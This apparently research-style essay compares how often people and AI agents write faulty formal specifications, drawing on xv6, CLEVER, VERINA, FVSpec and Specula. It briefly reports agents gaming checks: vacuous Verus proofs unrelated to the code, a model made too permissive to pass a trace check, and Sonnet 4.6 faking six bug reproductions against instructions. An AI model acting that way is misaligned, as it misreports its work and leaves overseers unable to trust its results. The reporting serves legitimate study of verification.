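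*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) relies on this kind of check to reduce how much text people must trust. Claude agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. They wrote a specification for each function, and a single theorem about the whole kernel depends on all of them. If the specifications of two parts conflict, Rocq rejects the proof of that theorem. An agent can therefore get a function's specification wrong without weakening the final guarantee. People still have to review the top-level theorem and the hardware model, because no further proof would reveal a mistake in them.

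De Moura claims more generally that wrong assumptions show up as obligations nobody can prove. This happened with the atomic writes but not with SSH, where the wrong assumption was in the code and did not appear in any obligation.

### Proofs of the wrong things

Agents given less guidance may not specify the program at all. In a September 2026 experiment, Dan Luu asked agents to implement Zstandard in Rust and tried 26 different instructions, such as to use a particular testing method or verification tool. He ran each version 160 times, half at a higher effort setting, and scored the programs with hidden tests.

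Agents told to use Verus, a verifier for Rust code, proved abstract facts, mostly about arithmetic, and nothing about the code they had written. Some of the proofs were vacuous. In one, the precondition required a, b and c each to be positive and no larger than a limit, and the postcondition stated the same thing about c, a and b. Agents told to use Lean also avoided the parts of the program most likely to contain bugs.

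Zstandard decoders have to read some of the data backwards, and agents often forgot this. A theorem about the order of the bits might have caught the mistake. The agents' ordinary tests missed it because the test data read the same in both directions. When Luu asked for differential testing, agents tended to write the same code twice with the same bug.

At the lower effort setting, the Verus group had the smallest share of fully correct programs of any group. Luu doesn't blame Verus for this, since those agents also wrote worse ordinary tests, possibly by coincidence. The agents had only the tool's name and documentation. Those in the SPARK project had detailed instructions, which they updated after each module, and a supervisor who reviewed their specifications. This may explain why the SPARK agents proved properties of the real code.

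### The same places as in human projects

The faults in agents' work fit the four places where human projects failed.

| Where the fault lay | Work by agents | Similar human cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stated property | SSH keys, FrodoKEM encoder, atomic writes, specifications for solver checkers, vacuous Verus proofs | Diem's sequence number, Chapar's check |
| Surrounding code | lean-zip's archive parser, output of a solver checker | shims in Verdi and Chapar |
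| Language or machine | overflow in Lean's runtime | stack overflow in Verdi |
| Checking | no prover bug reported | NuBuild, Lean's kernel |

Some of these assignments are debatable. People wrote Lean's runtime, so its overflow is a human fault that agents inherited by choosing Lean. Fonseca and colleagues counted Verdi's stack overflow as a shim bug, and the Lean overflow would move up a row under their rule. One could also treat the SSH and FrodoKEM code as unverified, because the proofs did not cover what it computed.

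The code behind the human-written specifications that ignored part of a method's output appeared to be correct, while the agents' code for SSH and FrodoKEM was wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents are more careless than people. Goldweber and colleagues, who found the human cases, examined finished systems, whose developers had already had time to remove such mistakes, whereas Philipp reports what went wrong during development. Human programmers surely swap fields too, but they usually fix the mistake without publishing it.

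The SPARK agents also proved much less about SSH than IronFleet's developers proved about their servers. A human team that proved only the absence of run-time errors would have been just as vulnerable to a swapped field. For these two faults, the choice of what to prove probably mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Running the software exposed four of the faults, in SSH, FrodoKEM, the archive parser and the Lean runtime, which fits the predictions. That pattern partly reflects how people looked for faults. Gopinathan used fuzzing, which finds crashes, while the solver checkers project relied on reviewers, who found weak specifications.

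## Error rates in human-written and model-written specifications

Case studies like the SPARK collection and lean-zip do not give error rates, and neither do the tests of human projects with IronSpec and FAST. To find out whether models write worse specifications than people, researchers have to give both the same tasks and check the results the same way. Two benchmarks of small programming problems, CLEVER and VERINA, allow a rough comparison. Each problem has an English description and a formal specification in Lean, which serves as the reference answer.

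People wrote CLEVER's reference specifications. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark as a curated set of 161 problems that avoids annotations by language models and specifications with vacuous solutions. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes the specifications for VERINA's 189 problems as manually curated and human-written. Curating can include correcting a model's draft, so models may have contributed to VERINA, but people approved the result.

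### How random tests expose a weak specification

Property-based testing generates random cases and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Programmers normally use it to test code. Feng (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, describes using it to test specifications. The tester needs a few inputs with their intended outputs, and makes three checks on each pair:

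- The precondition accepts the input.
- The postcondition accepts the intended output. If it doesn't, the specification is too strong.
- The postcondition rejects every other output. If it doesn't, the specification is too weak.

The last check covers infinitely many outputs, so the tool searches for a counterexample. Because random outputs are rarely close enough to the intended one to be informative, the tool also tries making small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list.

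One VERINA problem asks for the last position of a value in a sorted list, or −1 if the value is absent. The reference specification has two clauses. If the result is 0 or more, the list must contain the value at that position and nowhere later. If the result is −1, the value must not occur in the list.

For an empty list and the value 0, the right answer is −1, but the specification also accepts 0 and −2. It accepts −2 because neither clause applies to numbers below −1. It accepts 0 because Lean returns a default value for positions outside the list, and the default for integers is 0, which matches the given value. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list fixes both errors.

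A CLEVER problem asks for a number in binary with "db" at both ends, so the answer for 0 is "db0db". The specification also accepts "db/db" because it converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code for "/" is one lower, and Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so "/" counts as a zero. Changing one character of the correct answer exposed the fault. Random strings would be unlikely to reveal it, because they almost never begin and end with "db".

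The tests flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, about 10% overall. The other CLEVER specifications did not convert cleanly into the form the tool needed. Feng's blog post describes all 31 as too weak, but the more detailed list in the paper by Feng and colleagues classifies one CLEVER case as a bug in the reference program and another as a specification that may be wrong in some other way. The developers of both benchmarks acknowledged the reports.

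The 10% is the error rate for the human-written references, not for a language model, although Feng writes about validating specifications by language models.

### The same problems given to a model

Feng and colleagues also measured model-written specifications. Their system, LeetProof, has a language model write a specification, then sends it back for revision if another model flags a problem or a random test fails. They ran it on 188 VERINA problems and used Aristotle, an AI prover, to try to prove each result equivalent to the reference specification. When they could not establish equivalence, they compared the two specifications by hand.

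| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference at fault | 16 |
| Different but defensible | 17 |
| Model's specification too strict | 2 |
| Model's specification inconsistent with the problem | 3 |

The model's specifications were therefore faulty in 5 cases (2.7%) and the references in 16 (8.5%). This comparison somewhat favors the model, because its specifications had been through random testing and the references had not. The tests caught two errors that the reviewing model had missed, so without them the model's count would have been 7.

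An equivalent pair counts as correct even if both specifications contain the same mistake. This could easily happen, because VERINA has been public since 2025 and a model may have learned its reference specifications. But each shared mistake would add one error to both the human and model counts, so the human total would still be higher.

Twelve of the 16 faulty references were too weak, while all five of the model's errors made the specification too strict, at least in edge cases. In one type of error, the model added a tie-breaking rule that the problem didn't ask for. LeetProof's tests may encourage this, because a specification passes the last check only if it allows a single output. For a task with several right answers, such as splitting a list into small and large elements in any order, a good specification would fail that check.

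### An audit of CLEVER

Random testing found only some of the faults in CLEVER. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the audit that reported 80 flawed reference specifications, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it judged this impossible, it had to explain which specification was wrong or argue that both were reasonable readings. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every reported flaw in the reference specifications.

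The audit found more partly because the search for extra outputs doesn't target many of the faults it caught. Fifteen reference specifications were too strong because they used "and" in place of "if … then", the mistake mentioned earlier. They therefore required the input to be valid, which no program can satisfy when given an invalid input.

The finding that half of CLEVER's reference specifications were faulty does not predict the error rate in finished verified systems such as seL4 and IronFleet. Their developers had to make specifications and code agree, and a failed proof would have exposed most such mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* notes that CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four of its 161 problems. For nearly all the others, nobody had published a proof that a program met the specification.

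The audit also allows a comparison between people and Claude on the same problems. The table shows how many specifications Claude judged faulty in each run.

| Run | Human references | Claude's own |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 67 of 161 | 10 of 161 |
| Prompt with guidelines, examples and tests | 70 of 161 | 2 of 161 |

The gap is very large, but Claude was judging its own work. The researchers inspected its verdicts and found them reliable, and the other two agents independently blamed the reference in 77 of the 81 problems where the audit had found a faulty reference or helper function. The CLEVER team reviewed the verdicts on its own specifications, but no outside group did the same for Claude's. Later attempts to write and prove programs exposed a few faults in Claude's specifications that the comparison had missed. Still, the human references would have the lower error rate only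 if Claude had missed most of its own errors.

Claude mostly erred by leaving out a requirement or misreading the problem. Few of its errors were slips in Lean, which were the most common problem in the human references. This supports the earlier distinction between mistyped formulas and missing intentions.

In another 13 problems, the description allowed a reasonable reading that differed from the reference. One problem elsewhere in the benchmark is to check whether a date has the form mm-dd-yyyy, but the description doesn't make clear whether single-digit months are acceptable. CLEVER's scoring requires a proof of equivalence to one reference, so a specification based on a different reasonable reading fails.

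### Proofs against faulty references

Agents now complete most of the problems in CLEVER. In the original 2025 evaluation, older models with ten minutes per attempt got from the English description to a proved program on only one of 161 problems. In the audit, four problems turned out to be infeasible, two because they depended on unsolved mathematics. Claude produced a program, a proof and a specification it judged valid for 96% of the other 157, GPT-5.4 for 90% and Kimi for 75%.

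In an earlier experiment, the same team supplied the specification and program and asked agents only for the proof. The best agent proved 159 of VERINA's 183 sound entries. The provers also identified six faulty entries, fewer than the 16 that Feng and colleagues found by examining the specifications directly.

Claude still wrote and proved a program for 34 of the 81 flawed CLEVER references that the audit gave it. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 whose flaw seemed to make them weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64. The researchers used the type of mistake to infer whether a flaw made a reference weaker and did not check each case, so the split is approximate. A failed proof often exposes a specification that is too strong, but seldom one that is too weak. The human cases could only illustrate this pattern, while the split gives a rough measurement of it.

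### Specifications from ordinary Python tests

CLEVER and VERINA are small enough for people to examine each entry. This is much harder for the larger *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026). *FVSpec* starts from property-based tests that programmers wrote for ordinary Python projects. A test might require a sorting function to return the same elements in sorted order. Claude agents translated the code into Lean and turned each assertion in the test into a theorem for others to prove.

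The agents produced 9,415 Lean specifications from 2,772 tests, an average of 3.4 versions per test. They translated 2,623 of the 7,413 distinct tests in the public collection, or 35%.

The checks on these specifications mostly tested form. Lean had to accept each file, and a filter removed certain trivial theorems. The researchers then scored how much of each test's structure, such as its parameters, types and assertions, survived in Lean. The median score was 0.65 out of 1. This is not the share of specifications that were right, and Dougherty and colleagues warn that a high score does not guarantee that a specification means the same thing as its test.

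One example that scored 0.75 is based on Python code that stores weather and emergency alerts in a dictionary. A new alert replaces any old one with the same reference, and a cancellation deletes it. The Lean version only adds empty alerts to the end of a list, and its theorem states that adding every alert from a list gives back that list. The theorem is true but has little to do with the program. The scoring tool found none of the code that the test depended on and gave full marks for that part because there was nothing to compare, which inflated the score. The same thing happened with 40% of the specifications.

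In 41% of FVSpec's cases, the agents left a placeholder instead of producing a full Lean version of the code, so the theorem refers to a function whose behaviour is unknown. The agents represented databases, clocks and network connections as axioms, so the translation could not preserve a requirement that a response arrive within 100 milliseconds. FVSpec shows that models can produce thousands of specifications that Lean accepts, but its published measures don't show how many are faithful.

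### Models of 48 real systems

In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) checked their specifications against running code. Specula directs AI agents to describe existing software in TLA⁺, a language for modelling systems as states and the steps between them. The agents write a model of what the code does and a set of invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state the system can reach. A model checker then searches the model for a state that breaks an invariant. Like a proof of correctness, this method depends on the ability to state what correct behaviour is, though it doesn't prove the code correct.

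The agents first record what the code does during real runs and check that the model allows the same steps. This catches models that are too restrictive, but an agent can pass the check by making the model too permissive. While modelling Kudu, a database, an agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then matched the recorded run, but a delayed message could erase an entry that the system had already committed. Checking the model against an invariant exposed the mistake, and the agent changed the model to overwrite entries only when they conflict.

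If the model checker finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real program by controlling the order of events, and they are not allowed to insert an illegal state directly. Among violations that reached this stage, 47.5% reproduced as real bugs, while 48.8% were false alarms that led the agents to correct the model or an invariant. Each of the 48 systems needed at least one repair to its model, and 36 needed changes to their invariants. First drafts by Claude Opus 4.8, a strong language model, were therefore often wrong on real systems, though the agents fixed 91% of the errors in models and invariants at the first attempt.

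Specula found 249 bugs, of which 42 were already known. Its agents found 200 of the 249 through model checking and noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. About two thirds of the confirmed bugs came from four projects.

Cheng and colleagues report no false positives because they reproduced every reported bug in the code. Reproduction shows that the program does what the model predicted. It doesn't show whether the developers meant to rule out that behaviour, because the agent wrote the invariant. MongoDB, for instance, can report an entry as committed before saving it to disk, which would break the usual rule for such systems. Specula's agents learned from the project's history that this was deliberate and wrote a weaker invariant. The 68 confirmations are therefore better evidence of what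 the developers intended than the 249 reproductions.

The code and its comments were among the sources for 87% of the invariants, so an agent could mistake a bug for intended behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw models make this mistake when writing specifications for faulty programs. In Specula, the agents must cite evidence and also read bug reports and documentation, which should help. But missing invariants produce no alarms, so these results can't show how many there were.

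The results also depended heavily on the model. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, 10 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. Sonnet faked six reproductions by inserting illegal states, despite instructions not to. An error rate reported for "language models" therefore describes only the model and tools tested.

### From small functions to kernels and protocols

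On short problems, recent models wrote better specifications than the people who wrote the references. The results on VERINA and CLEVER therefore do not support the idea that models are generally worse than people at writing specifications. *VERINA* (2025) argues that its findings should carry over from Lean to verifiers such as Dafny and Verus because the main difficulties are similar. Extending them to a kernel or a distributed protocol is much harder to justify.

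Most CLEVER problems concern a single function, and the description says in a few sentences what it should do. IronFleet's users expected protection against duplicate requests, but the specification did not require it. An author of a CLEVER specification has far fewer unstated expectations to discover.

The functions in these benchmarks also take a value and return a value. They rarely need a shim, a model of the network or a description of the processor, so the benchmarks offer almost no chance to repeat the mistakes in QBFT's attacker model or CompCert's register rules. This means we can't use them to learn whether a language model would make such mistakes more often than a person.

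An error rate that looks small for one function could still mean that most large systems contain a faulty specification. If each specification had a 2.7% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a system with 100 of them would have about a 93% chance of containing at least one faulty specification. This calculation is crude, because a proof that connects the specifications would expose some of the faults.

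Error rates in human-written specifications are just as hard to transfer from one setting to another. People who build a benchmark write many unrelated specifications and may never use them, while the seL4 and CompCert teams worked with theirs for years and had reason to correct them whenever a proof failed.

### What a fair comparison would measure

A fairer study would give people and models the same requirements and similar opportunities to test and revise. The requirements should be unpublished, so that no model can have learned the answers. Reviewers would judge each specification without knowing who wrote it, and would accept any reasonable reading of the requirements. They would also need to judge specifications that two authors agree on, because both could be wrong.

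A study of specification errors should count mistakes in preconditions separately from mistakes in postconditions. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a specification whose postcondition got a perfect test score, accepting every correct output and rejecting every incorrect one. But its precondition accepted none of the required inputs, so any program would satisfy the specification. They wrote this example themselves, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake.

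Missing results can also distort a ranking. Nair and colleagues compared four methods of having GPT-5.6 write specifications. One method ranked second for similarity to the VERINA references when they averaged all available scores, but fourth when they used only the 32 problems for which all four methods had scores. Leaving out specifications that a study's tools can't process, as happened with 57 of CLEVER's 161, could distort a ranking in the same way.

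The tasks would need to include whole systems with a network, a disk or an attacker. *Vero* (2026) is a step toward this because it turns real software repositories into Lean problems. People approve the specifications, and agents write the proofs and sometimes the code. Because the agents do not write the specifications, *Vero* can't measure how well they would, but similar repositories could be used to build tasks that test this.

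Finally, each participant should write both a program and a specification, so that researchers could measure what share of the wrong programs satisfy a specification written by the same person or model. None of these studies measured that share for both people and models, although the result depended heavily on it in the fictional example of 1,000 modules.
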